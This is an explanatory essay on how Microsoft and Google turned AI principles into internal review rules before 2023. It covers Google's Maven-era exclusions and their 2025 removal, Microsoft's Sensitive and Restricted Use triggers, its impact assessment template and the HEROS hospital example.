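# How companies reviewed AI use cases before 2023

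## Why companies turned AI principles into internal rules

Between 2018 and 2022, Microsoft, Google and a few other technology companies wrote internal rules on which artificial intelligence (AI) products their staff could build and who could buy them. The rules included lists of prohibited or restricted uses, forms for product teams to describe possible harms, committees for difficult cases, and application procedures for customers who wanted the riskier services. The companies did most of this ahead of legislation. In *The Future Computed* (2018), a book on AI and society, Microsoft's leaders wrote that "AI law" did not yet exist as a distinct field and that they expected it to take more than a couple of years to emerge.

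The rules grew out of much shorter public documents. A corporate AI principle is a brief statement of a value that a company promises to respect in all its AI work. In January 2018, Microsoft's president and its head of AI research announced six principles alongside a book (Smith and Shum, 2018): fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. In June 2018, Google published seven objectives: social benefit, avoidance of unfair bias, safety, accountability to people, privacy, scientific excellence, and availability for uses consistent with the principles. Google also listed a few applications it would not pursue, including weapons.

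### What a principle leaves open

Google's second objective is to avoid "unfair bias". Suppose an engineer is building software to predict which loan applicants will repay, and finds that it rejects applicants from one group more often than applicants from another. The objective does not specify whether the rejection rates or the error rates should match, how large a gap is acceptable, or who must approve it. Google conceded in the same text that telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple" and that the distinction differs across cultures. Similarly, under the first objective, Google committed to proceed where a project's likely benefits substantially exceed its foreseeable risks, but it did not say how to weigh the two or who would do so.

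A salesperson may also find that the principles conflict. If a police force asks to buy face recognition, one principle (social benefit) may support the sale while others (privacy, unfair bias) weigh against it, and neither company's list ranks its values. Google described its principles as "concrete standards" that would govern research and product development, but that description is hard to accept for the seven objectives. Only the list of excluded applications comes close to something an employee could apply, and even that depends heavily on how one reads phrases such as "principal purpose".

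Microsoft's early experience suggests that teams needed more concrete guidance than principles alone provided. In autumn 2019 the company issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook much more detailed than its six principles, and piloted it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Microsoft (2021) reported that the teams liked the examples of how problems arise but sometimes struggled with the open-ended text. They asked for more concrete requirements, templates, tools and a better fit with the way they already worked. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures on how many teams had trouble, but a company has little reason to invent complaints about its own rulebook. The second version, completed in June 2022, moved in the direction the teams had asked for.

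### Project Maven and Google's principles

At Google, the demand for a written rule came from employees. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used machine learning to help analysts interpret video from 1,100 military drones. According to The Intercept (2018), it was meant to improve the targeting of strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract in September 2017 through an intermediary, ECS Federal, and did not publicise it. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's involvement in March 2018.

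A letter of protest then circulated inside Google. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that it had more than 3,100 signatures by early April, including those of dozens of senior engineers. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that the total later passed 4,000 and that at least a dozen employees resigned. Besides an end to the Pentagon contract, the signatories wanted Google to "[d]raft, publicize, and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (petition quoted in Fortune, 2018).

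Google also had a lot of money at stake. The Intercept reported that Google executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, while the company internally expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She did not promise that Google would refuse other military AI work. Six days later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, published the AI Principles.

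Sources differ on whether the protest caused the principles. 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) reports that Pichai and other leaders had been working on them since the backlash, and ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* also describes them as a response to the petition. But Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the start of work on an "ethical charter" to 2017, before the contract became public. The two accounts are compatible, since a draft may well have existed already and the protest may have determined when it appeared and how it dealt with weapons. However, the 2017 date rests on a statement Google made years later, while it is on record that the two announcements in June 2018 came close together.

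Google ruled out AI for weapons but said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It therefore still accepted the military as a customer but limited what the military could use the technology for. In the same year, Google set up a central Responsible Innovation team, initially with half a dozen full-time employees, to put its principles into practice.

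### Microsoft's path from an article to an office

Microsoft's own histories describe no comparable revolt. They start with a June 2016 article, "The Partnership of the Future", in which chief executive Satya Nadella proposed a framework for relations between people and AI. Digital Trends counted ten "laws" in it. Six were about AI itself, including that it must assist humanity and be transparent. Nadella offered the laws as a basis for debate, and nobody at Microsoft had to apply them to a product.

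The next step was the Aether Committee, an internal group of experts from research, engineering, law and policy who advise Microsoft's leadership on AI ethics. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, founded the committee with Brad Smith and chaired it. Sources disagree about whether it was founded in 2016 or 2017. Microsoft's 2020 fact sheet, *Our approach to responsible AI*, gives 2016. The page *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website also gives 2016 for the founding, but has 2017 as the committee's first year. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* places the founding in 2017, and a timeline in Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (2023) appears to do so too. Probably Horvitz and Smith set up the committee in 2016 and it began work in 2017.

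Aether helped shape the six principles of January 2018, and later that year it began to review individual cases that raised serious risks. But it remained an advisory body. In 2019, GeekWire reported, Harry Shum told a conference that Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an AI ethics review to its checklist of privacy, security and accessibility audits for products before release. The same year Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the case reviews. The office also writes the company-wide rules, helps employees and customers follow them, and works on public policy. Aether continued to advise on new questions.

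For AI, Microsoft copied the structure it already used for privacy, security and accessibility, which it calls a hub-and-spoke model. Central experts set the rules, and appointed employees in the engineering and sales teams, called Responsible AI Champions, spotted problems.

### The AI products of the time

The products of 2018 help explain the rules. Microsoft sold ready-made components for vision, speech and language that developers built into their own software. It had announced in 2015 that its software identified objects in a standard set of photographs as accurately as people do, and in 2017 that its speech recognition matched professional transcribers, with an error rate of 5.1 percent on a standard test. PowerPoint could caption a presentation in more than 60 languages. Google used AI to translate text, give driving directions and help pathologists grade prostate cancer. Its cloud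 division also considered selling face recognition and software to judge creditworthiness.

Nearly all of these products did one thing. Microsoft wrote in *The Future Computed* that most progress so far had come in "narrow tasks" such as playing a game, recognising an image or predicting traffic. It is usually clear what such a product can do, and the harm depends far more on the setting. A face matcher that sorts a family's holiday photographs may run on the same code as one that picks out strangers from a police car, but the second can lead to the arrest of the wrong person. It was therefore natural to ask what a product was used for.

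Sellers also often did not know how their AI would be used. Microsoft wanted to give the building blocks of AI to "every individual and organization", and when a company sells components, the buyers decide what to make with them. The rules therefore had to apply to sales staff and customers as well as engineers.

### Models, systems and uses

A *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output, such as one that takes two photographs of faces and returns a similarity score. A *system* is the working product around the model, which here includes the camera, the database of stored faces, the score above which the software reports a match, and the screen where an operator sees the result. A *use* is what somebody does with the system in a particular place, such as an airline checking passengers against their passport photographs at the gate. The same model can be part of many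 systems, and one system can have several uses.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* makes a similar distinction between a "model layer" and an "applications layer". It places most of the effects on people's safety and rights at the applications layer, because the impact of AI varies so much by scenario. The company had already tested at both levels before it launched its AI-assisted Bing search engine in February 2023. It probed GPT-4, the underlying language model, without additional safeguards, and then tested the finished search product separately.

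A *use-based rule* depends on who uses an AI system, where and for what. Microsoft applied one when it turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, but it kept selling face recognition for other purposes. A *capability-based rule* depends on what a model can do, whatever its developer sells it for. For example, a company could forbid the release of any model, even as a homework tutor, if tests show that it can break into well-defended computer networks. To apply a use-based rule, a company has to find out what the customer intends, whereas it can apply a capability-based rule by testing the model alone.

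Google's principles were only partly of the first kind. In the seventh objective, the company committed to weighing four factors: the primary purpose and likely use of a technology, whether it was unique or generally available, the scale of its impact, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom solution. The first factor includes how "adaptable to a harmful use" a product is, and judging that requires asking what other people could do with the product. The 2018 principles therefore covered capability, but only as one consideration among several, with no test for it and no level at which a project had to stop.

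### The common sequence of steps

The two companies' procedures were broadly similar. Suppose a bank wants to buy software that ranks loan applicants. The vendor's staff first check the use against the company's lists and criteria to decide whether it is forbidden, routine or in need of closer review. At Microsoft, this software would need closer review because access to credit affects a person's life opportunities. The product team then fills in an assessment of what the software is for, whom it affects (the applicants as well as the bank) and what could go wrong. Routine cases can stay with the team and its local advisers, while hard or unprecedented ones go to a central office and, if necessary, a panel of senior people. The reviewers may refuse the project, but they probably more often set conditions, such as requiring the team to measure error rates for different groups of applicants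 or a bank employee to make the final decision.

The last step is to control who uses the service and for what. The bank has to state its intended use and accept terms that bind it to that use, and the vendor can turn the application down. Microsoft added this step later, when its case reviews led to the Limited Access policy, under which customers must apply for the more sensitive services. Google's cloud division handled the same problem with a separate committee of four senior executives, who examined proposed custom projects for clients and had to approve each one unanimously.

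## How uses were sorted: prohibited, restricted and sensitive

A committee can only examine the projects that reach it, so a company first needs to define which uses of AI need scrutiny. Microsoft relied mainly on three broad descriptions of harm and told staff to report any project that fitted one of them. It also kept an internal list of restricted uses. Google published a short list of application areas it would not enter.

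### Microsoft's five categories of use

Microsoft set out its categories in a June 2022 guide to the impact assessment, the form that its product teams fill in for every AI system. In the guide, Microsoft (2022) tells a team to list as many uses of the system as it can think of, "no matter how outlandish they seem at first", and then to sort them. Three categories concern what the team built the system to do:

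- An *intended use* is one that the team designs and tests the system for. The team writes down who uses the system, for what and where. For software that identifies people by their faces, one example is an organisation letting staff into a controlled space such as an office.
- An *unsupported use* is one that the team can reasonably foresee but did not design or evaluate the system for, or one that Microsoft advises customers to avoid. A team may have built software to read handwriting, for instance, without ever testing whether it can tell a genuine signature from a forged one.
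- *Misuse* includes hacking the system, using it to cause harm, and operating it wrongly by mistake.

An intended or unsupported use can also fall into either of the other two categories. The Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits on a *Restricted Use*, typically on its development or deployment. A *Sensitive Use* matches at least one of three descriptions of harm, which Microsoft calls triggers. In the guide's worked example, a hospital scheduling tool, the team finds that every use on its list is Sensitive, including those it did not intend, and that none is Restricted.

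Because of this overlap, a team could not avoid review by declaring a dangerous application out of scope. If it sold face recognition for office doors but could foresee the police using it on the street, it still had to check the police use against the triggers. But the check covered only the uses the team thought of. Microsoft allowed teams with a platform technology, which customers could put to many purposes, to list "one or a few examples" of intended uses, and it accepted settings as broad as "at work" or "online". Such a list could easily miss a customer's harmful use.

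The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022) also set different duties for the two labels. A team with a Restricted Use had to record it in the assessment and follow the existing requirements for that use. A team with a Sensitive Use had to report it to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any requirements that came out of the review. Teams had to check for both kinds of use again at least once a year.

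### The three triggers, before and after rewording

Microsoft has published two versions of the triggers. The earlier wording is in its training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, and the later wording is in the impact assessment template that Microsoft (2022) released alongside the guide.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Services and opportunities | *Denial of consequential services*: the use "might directly result in the denial" of services or support, such as finance, housing, insurance, education, employment or healthcare | *Consequential impact on legal position or life opportunities*: use or misuse "could affect" a person's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, work, schooling, healthcare, housing, insurance or welfare, "or the terms on which they are provided" |
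| Injury | *Risk of harm*: the use might create a "significant risk of physical, emotional, or psychological harm" | *Risk of physical or psychological injury*: use or misuse could result in "significant physical or psychological injury" |
| Human rights | *Infringement on human rights*: the use might result in a "significant restriction" of personal freedom, expression, assembly, privacy and so on | *Threat to human rights*: use or misuse could "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine" a person's ability to realise their human rights |

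Microsoft's 2022 wording made the services trigger much wider. It covers the terms of a loan as well as access to it. Under the earlier wording, a team could have argued that the trigger did not apply to software that approved every applicant but charged some a higher interest rate, because nobody was denied a loan. Microsoft also dropped the word "directly". A team could have used that word to argue that a tool that only scores applicants for a human loan officer does not itself deny anyone a loan. The 2022 wording also added legal status and welfare.

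The injury trigger became broader in one way and narrower in another. "Significant" described the risk in the earlier version and describes the injury in the later one. The new wording therefore better covers a small chance of grave injury, but it covers frequent, mild distress less well, especially as Microsoft removed the word "emotional". The earlier text also gave examples, including life-or-death military decisions and "almost any scenario involving children or other vulnerable people". The 2022 template omits them, but Microsoft notes there that it removed examples before releasing the document, so its own staff may still have seen them.

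Microsoft's wording on human rights changed from "significant restriction" to any restriction, and the new version added that AI can affect nearly every internationally recognised right. Taken literally, the new wording would cover an email spam filter, which affects freedom of expression. No company would want a central office to examine every spam filter, so in practice employees had to decide for themselves how serious a restriction had to be to count. Both versions describe harm to "an individual", which suits lending and policing better than harm to a whole society.

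### What is public about the Restricted Uses list

Outsiders know much less about the Restricted Uses. Microsoft has disclosed that the Office of Responsible AI writes the list and updates it periodically, and that teams must consult the current version whenever they complete or review an assessment. The template refers to uses under "a legal or internal policy restriction", so the list presumably draws on both law and company policy. But the template has only an empty box for the team to fill in, and the Standard refers to "defined Restricted Uses" without giving the definitions, so it is unclear how many entries the list had in 2022, how many were outright bans, and who could grant an exception. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD published, repeats the general description almost word for word.

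The only entries Microsoft appears to have confirmed date from after 2022. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, and the bans took effect in February 2025. In a January 2025 blog post, *Innovating in line with the European Union’s AI Act*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, reported that the company was creating "new restricted uses in our internal company policy" to ensure that it would not design or deploy systems for purposes the Act prohibits. Microsoft also sent its engineering teams screening questions to find existing products that might fall under the bans, and kept the questions in its review software for new products.

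Emotion recognition in schools or workplaces is one of the banned practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025). Microsoft had previously assessed such uses case by case. When it announced the new Standard in June 2022, it committed to carefully analysing all systems that claim to infer emotions, with the Sensitive Uses process giving guidance on high-impact cases (Microsoft, 2022). Emotion recognition in schools or workplaces became a Restricted Use once a law forbade it.

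For the years before 2023, there are only possible examples of entries on companies' internal lists of restrictions. Fortune (2022) reports that in 2020 Microsoft pledged not to sell facial recognition to police departments until federal regulation existed. The pledge would be an obvious entry on such a list, but whether Microsoft had one is a guess.

### Google's four excluded areas

Google's 2018 list had four entries: technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm"; weapons; some kinds of surveillance; and technologies with a purpose contrary to international law and human rights. Each entry had a qualifying phrase, and these phrases largely determined how much the list excluded.

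Under the entry on overall harm, Google would go ahead with a product that posed a "material risk of harm" only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The entry did not rule out any particular kind of product. The first of Google's seven objectives called for almost the same comparison, so a reviewer who had applied that objective would get little more from this entry.

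The weapons entry was more specific, covering weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. It plainly prohibited software to steer a missile and allowed payroll software for an army. Much of what a military buys from a technology company falls between the two.

The text supports two readings of Project Maven, Google's contract to help analyse drone video for the Pentagon. One reviewer might decide that the software's principal purpose is sorting video, and that it does not "directly" facilitate injury because an analyst and a commander stand between it and any strike. That reviewer would approve the project. Another might look at the "implementation", note that the Pentagon wanted the analysis partly to improve its strikes, and refuse. Software that finds people in aerial video could also be used for search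 and rescue, which Google named as military work it would continue.

Google did not have to choose between these readings in public because it had already decided to let the Maven contract lapse. In *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, Kelleher (2018) objected to the principles' vagueness on the day they came out, and the Maven case supports his objection.

Google excluded surveillance only if it violated "internationally accepted norms", and it did not name a treaty or body that could define those norms. Because governments disagree sharply over practices such as the bulk collection of phone records, a reviewer could conclude that no accepted norm exists for a project to violate. This makes the exclusion weakest for the most contested forms of surveillance.

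The entry on "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" in Google's list applied only to a technology's purpose. Software to speed up asylum decisions would probably pass because its purpose is lawful, even if its errors send people back to danger. Microsoft's human rights trigger would apply to the same software because it also covered effects, including those of misuse. However, the trigger led only to a review, whereas Google had promised not to build anything on its list.

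### Closed lists and open triggers

A closed list names the uses a company forbids or limits, while an open trigger describes a kind of harm and leaves employees to recognise it in their own projects.

The main advantage of a list is predictability. A salesperson can look up a concrete entry in a minute and tell the customer no, and a colleague would give the same answer. If the company publishes the list, outsiders can also hold the company to it. Google published its list, but the qualifiers in it made decisions hard to predict. Microsoft's list may have made decisions predictable, but it was internal, so outsiders couldn't hold the company to it.

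A list also covers only the uses its writers thought of. Google's list, for example, did not mention lending, so it did not help when the cloud division's reviewers turned down a creditworthiness product in 2019. Google instead explained that decision, which turned out to be one of its more important refusals, by its objective on unfair bias.

An open trigger can cover a product nobody foresaw, and it allows finer distinctions. In a case Microsoft uses to train staff, a law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition for traffic stops, checking people into prison and confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported all three uses. Microsoft declined to support the traffic stops but agreed to a trial inside the prison, with safeguards. A list entry for "police facial recognition" would have blocked all three uses, while an entry for street patrols would have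 allowed the prison uses without safeguards.

However, that case was reviewed only because an employee reported it. An open trigger depends on someone noticing the possible harm and being willing to report it, and that person often works on the team that wants to release the product or close the sale. Microsoft tried to reduce the problem by training engineers and sellers and by appointing Responsible AI Champions outside the central office. But unreported cases leave no record, so the company would struggle to estimate how many it missed.

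The two methods can be combined, and Microsoft has argued for doing so in law as well. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a Microsoft witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was useful to start with triggers for higher risk. Legislators could then name specific uses, such as employment and education, "where there is readiness to go further", and revise the examples over time.

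Entries can also come from decisions on single cases. When Microsoft turned down the California police department that wanted face recognition on patrol, it called the use "premature", Biometric Update reports. In May 2024 Microsoft prohibited much the same use in writing. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* describes a new code of conduct for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The code bars police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras. In PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Facial-Recognition Ban Points to Growing Qualms Over Privacy*, a spokesperson confirmed that the code also ruled out facial recognition by or for US law enforcement agencies. The code applies to customers of one service, and its relation to the internal list is unknown.

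### Google's removal of its list in 2025

Google kept its list for more than six years. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that all four entries appeared in an archived copy of the principles from 30 January 2025 and had been removed by 4 February.

Google announced new principles that day in *Responsible AI*, a post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They also cited common standards published since 2018 by the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies, as well as a global competition for AI leadership. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI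 that "supports national security". The post does not mention weapons or surveillance. A spokesperson sent the same post to Love, Solon and Alba (2025) when they asked for comment for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*.

Google dropped the old list's entries on weapons and surveillance, the two that named a field of application. It kept the two broadest qualifiers, still promising to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) adds that the principles now call for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

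The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, accused Google of breaking its promise. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) objects that Google replaced its commitments with vague language that would allow work on military weapons and surveillance. EPIC reads the text correctly. A proposal for targeting software would once have had to fall outside the weapons prohibition, but now Google only has to weigh its benefits and risks. The removal of the prohibition does not by itself show that Google took on such work.

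Some of Google's reasons are stronger than others. A rule about "principal purpose" does little for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose, but that doesn't justify dropping the rule for custom military projects, where the purpose is usually clear. Google still distinguishes between custom work and widely available tools. The appeal to common standards is also weak, because the post cites the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is voluntary and does not forbid any application. Only the national security argument bears on weapons, and it amounts to a change of mind about whether Google should help to build them.

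Google could make this change in a day because nobody outside the company had to agree to it. Because the list was public, reporters could spot the change by comparing the new page with an archived copy. Microsoft's list was unpublished, so it could delete an entry without anyone outside noticing. The entries Microsoft took from the EU's AI Act are harder to abandon, because the Act provides for fines of up to 7 percent of a company's global revenue.

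## Microsoft's impact assessment, step by step

At Microsoft, a product team sorted the uses of its AI system as part of a form called the impact assessment. The team completed the form before it started building the system and kept the form up to date afterwards. The team also used it to work out which other duties in the Responsible AI Standard applied to its product.

### From a principle to a duty

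*Governing AI* describes the Standard's four levels. Principles are the company's enduring values, and goals are the outcomes that teams must achieve to uphold them. Requirements are the steps toward each goal, and tools and practices help teams carry out those steps. In a reference guide to the Standard, Microsoft credits this structure to a 2020 report on AI ethics from the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation.

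Under the fairness principle, for example, goal F1 is for AI systems to give different demographic groups a similar quality of service. One of F1's nine requirements is that the team write down the largest difference in performance it will accept between groups. Another is to test the system against that figure, and Microsoft recommends Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, for this.

Suppose an engineer's lending software rejects one group more often than another. A principle that only calls for "fairness" leaves the engineer to decide whether that means error rates or rejection rates. With F1 and F2, the engineer no longer has to choose, because F1 covers how well the system performs and F2 covers the rates at which it allocates resources such as credit. The team still has to decide how large a gap to accept.

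Version 2 of the Standard has 17 goals and 87 numbered requirements.

| Principle | Goals | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fitness for purpose; A4 data governance and management; A5 human oversight and control | All |
| Transparency | T1 intelligibility for decision-making; T2 communication to stakeholders; T3 disclosure of AI interaction | T2: all. T1: systems that inform decisions by or about people. T3: systems that could pass for a human or produce realistic fake media |
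| Fairness | F1 quality of service; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities; F3 minimisation of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | F1: systems that may work less well for some groups. F2: systems that directly affect access to finance, education, jobs, healthcare, housing, insurance or welfare. F3: systems that describe or depict people, cultures or society |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remediations; RS3 ongoing monitoring, feedback and evaluation | All |
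| Privacy and security | PS1 compliance with the privacy standard; PS2 compliance with the security policy | Wherever those company rules apply |
| Inclusiveness | I1 compliance with accessibility standards | Wherever those standards apply |

Nine of the goals applied to every AI system. A team could rule out a transparency or fairness goal that did not fit its product, but it had to explain why on the form. The goals on privacy, security and inclusiveness had no requirements of their own and referred teams to existing company rules.

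Requirements were binding, while tools and practices were only recommended. The June 2022 text mentions red teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to provoke harmful outputs, only once, as a recommendation under F3. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that it asked teams to find harms this way as part of goal RS2. The company's practice may have become stricter in between, as its teams began to build on large language models.

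### What changed after version 1

Microsoft circulated version 1 of the Standard only inside the company, and much of what is public about it comes from a January 2021 blog post, which describes the version's contents as "considerations". The impact assessment was already compulsory. Staff could practise it in a workshop called Envision AI, which was based on real situations from a Microsoft project on personal assistants. In 2020, more than 145,000 employees took a mandatory course that covered the Standard.

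Version 2 replaced the open-ended considerations with requirements grouped under goals. A core group of more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote it, according to Microsoft's reference guide. Employees saw a preview in January 2021, about 17 months before the final text came out.

Some of the new text came from a product failure. In March 2020 an academic study reported that speech-to-text software from across the industry had an error rate nearly twice as high for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release tests had not covered enough of the variety in people's speech. It brought in a sociolinguist, set out to collect more data, and recorded in the Standard the steps it had followed. Under F1, a team therefore had to start by identifying the groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a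 combination of factors, such as older women, before it tested anything.

Microsoft has since updated the Standard again to address AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

### When the form was due and who approved it

Goal A1 contains three requirements about the form. The first, A1.1, required a team to complete the assessment early, typically while defining the product's purpose. The second, A1.2, required the team to go through the form with its reviewers and get all the required approvals before development started. At that stage a team can drop a feature without wasting much work, but it also knows the least about how the system will behave.

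Each part of the company chose its reviewers through its own compliance process, and the team named them on the form's first page. Under Microsoft's template, the manager in charge of the product (the "PM") should at a minimum verify that the assessment was complete, which is much easier than judging whether the harms are acceptable. Unless a product had a Sensitive Use, the Standard did not require anyone outside the team's own part of the company to read the form.

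Under A1.3, a team had to update the assessment and have it reviewed again at least once a year, whenever the team added an intended use, and before the product moved to a new release stage, such as from a limited trial to general sale. Switching to a more capable model did not by itself require an update, so a team that kept the same uses and release stage could wait for the annual one. The team did have to revise its customer documentation sooner if the product's functions changed.

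Under Goal A2, Microsoft required teams to record Restricted Uses (A2.1) and report Sensitive Uses (A2.2). Teams had to notify the Office of Responsible AI of a Restricted Use only at the yearly check (A2.3), so the office could learn of one up to a year late unless the rules for that use required an earlier report.

### The template's five sections

The blank template runs to 17 pages and has five sections:

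1. *System information.* The team describes in plain language what it is building and why, where it will release the system, in which languages, and on what dates. It notes whether the system includes models from other systems, and it lists the intended uses.
2. *Intended uses.* For each intended use, the team explains how the system will solve the problem, lists the people it affects, and sets out the benefits and harms for each of them. It also names the demographic groups that a fairness goal should protect.
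3. *Adverse impact.* The team records restricted and unsupported uses, known limitations, and the effects of failure and misuse. It then answers yes or no to the three Sensitive Use triggers.
4. *Data requirements.* The team states what data the system needs, given its uses and locations, and whether existing data sets are large and suitable enough.
5. *Summary of impact.* The team collects all the harms in one table, matches each to a goal or another remedy, marks which goals apply, and obtains the reviewers' signatures.

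Microsoft's accompanying guide helps with the harder questions. On fitness for purpose, Microsoft warns that pictures of people smiling do not realistically represent emotion, because emotion, unlike a smile, is an internal state. For the third section, Microsoft suggests the team think like a hacker, consider what a non-expert might assume about the system, and imagine a very negative news story about it.

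Most answers are free text, but the second section includes four multiple-choice scales for how proven the technology is, how complex the task is, how closely people supervise the system and how unpredictable its surroundings are. Microsoft put software that writes prose from a user's prompt in the highest category of task complexity, which is for tasks where people would struggle to agree on the best answer.

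These scales were not combined into a score. Choosing the riskiest answer on all four would not by itself trigger a central review or any extra safeguard. The answers were meant to inform the reviewers, so their value depended on how much the reviewers knew and how closely they read.

### A hospital bed system, worked through

Microsoft's guide applies the form to an imaginary product, the Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System (HEROS). The software predicts how long each patient will stay in hospital. Its developers trained it on one hospital's records of medical histories, types of surgery, lengths of stay, staffing and schedules.

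HEROS has two intended uses. Hospital staff use the predictions to allocate beds to surgery patients in the recovery wing, and administrators use them to schedule nurses' shifts. The team then lists other ways people might use the software. An insurer could refuse to pay for any stay longer than HEROS predicted, or staff could turn patients away when the system predicts the hospital will be full. The team has not designed or tested HEROS for either purpose, so it labels both as unsupported uses. It also imagines employees hacking into the system to change nurses' shifts, which it labels as misuse.

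The team finds that all five uses are Sensitive Uses and none is Restricted, and it submits the system for review. Microsoft does not explain the reasoning, but the trigger on life opportunities covers access to healthcare, insurance and employment, and all five uses fall into those areas.

Next, the team works out who is affected by the first intended use. The guide has ten prompts, which include end users, "decision subjects" (the people the system makes predictions about), bystanders and regulators. One team member suggests that the patients are the end users. A colleague objects that the staff operate the system, and the others agree. The team lists emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately, because emergency patients have more varied injuries and sometimes no medical history, which makes predictions about them less accurate.

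It leaves out past patients, on the grounds that their records are anonymous and the running system cannot affect them. This is questionable because anonymous records can sometimes be traced back to individuals. The choice also shows how much the result depends on a few colleagues' judgment.

For scheduled surgery patients, the team lists the main benefit as knowing roughly how long they will be in hospital, so that they can arrange childcare. It also identifies two harms. A wrong prediction could disrupt a patient's recovery if the software allocates beds without human approval, and staff who misread the predictions could give a patient a bed for too short a time.

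A third harm comes up under the form's questions on fairness. Low-income patients may have had short hospital stays because they could not afford longer ones. The software would learn this pattern and predict short stays for these patients even when they are seriously ill, which would limit their access to a bed.

The team copies this harm into the summary table and looks for a goal that addresses it. Both F1 and F2 seem to fit, since each involves comparing demographic groups, but the team chooses F2 because HEROS allocates a healthcare resource. It then writes a plan to evaluate the data and the system's performance for low-income patients, and to reassess the design if it finds disparities in predicted stays or bed allocation.

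A stronger reason for choosing F2 than the one in the guide is that testing accuracy alone can miss the harm. Poorer patients did leave early, so a prediction that they will matches the hospital's records. A team that tested only accuracy, as F1 might suggest, could find HEROS equally accurate for rich and poor patients and pass it. To see the harm, the team has to look at who gets a bed and for how long. Even then, equal rates would not prove that the system is fair if low-income patients arrive sicker and need more care.

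The prompts for harms follow the Standard's goals, which makes it easy to connect a harm to a remedy. They help less with problems the goals do not cover, such as the electricity a system consumes. If a harm matched no goal, the team had to devise its own mitigation.

### Release criteria

The plan for low-income patients still lacks a *Responsible Release Criterion*, the Standard's term for a level of performance that the team sets in advance and then tests the system against. Under F2, the team has to write down this criterion as the largest difference it will accept between the rates at which groups receive a resource.

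Suppose 80 percent of better-off patients get a recovery bed for as long as they need it, compared with 72 percent of low-income patients. The gap is 8 percentage points in absolute terms, or 10 percent in relative terms. The system would pass if the team had set the maximum gap at 10 points, but fail if it had chosen 5. Microsoft let teams choose the maximum gap and whether to measure it in absolute or relative terms.

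The consequences of missing a target varied from goal to goal:

| Subject | What the team had to do |
|---|---|
| Human oversight (A5) and intelligibility (T1) | Consult the reviewers named in the form, and the Office of Responsible AI for a Sensitive Use, and write a plan for managing the gap until it can be closed |
| Quality of service (F1) and allocation (F2) | Reassess the design, record any "justifiable factors" that explain the remaining gap, and publish information for customers |
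| Reliability and safety (RS1) | Reassess the intended uses and update the documentation |
| Fitness for purpose (A3), if the evidence does not support an intended use | Stop presenting it as an intended use and tell current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system |
| A Sensitive Use with extra quality requirements (RS3) | Send the results to the Office of Responsible AI, which decides how to proceed |

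None of these "release criteria" automatically stopped a release. A team that fell short on human oversight or intelligibility could still go ahead with a written plan. Reviewers looked at the assessment again before each release stage and could object then. The central office had explicit power to decide only over some Sensitive Uses.

For F3, on stereotyping and demeaning outputs, teams had to test the system and try to reduce the problem but did not have to set a target. Microsoft noted that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than those for the other kinds of unfairness. That is a reasonable explanation, but the fairness goal most relevant to software that generates text or images was still the least demanding.

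The case for letting teams set their own criteria is that no single figure could suit all of Microsoft's products. An error rate that is harmless in a spelling checker could be dangerous in HEROS. A team may also need a stricter limit for one use of a product than for another, which the Standard allowed. The people building a product are also likely to know which errors matter most and how to measure them.

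The drawback was that the team wanting to release a product also set the threshold it had to meet, so two teams with similar products could set very different thresholds. Reviewers could challenge a lax threshold, but the Standard gave them no benchmark to compare it with.

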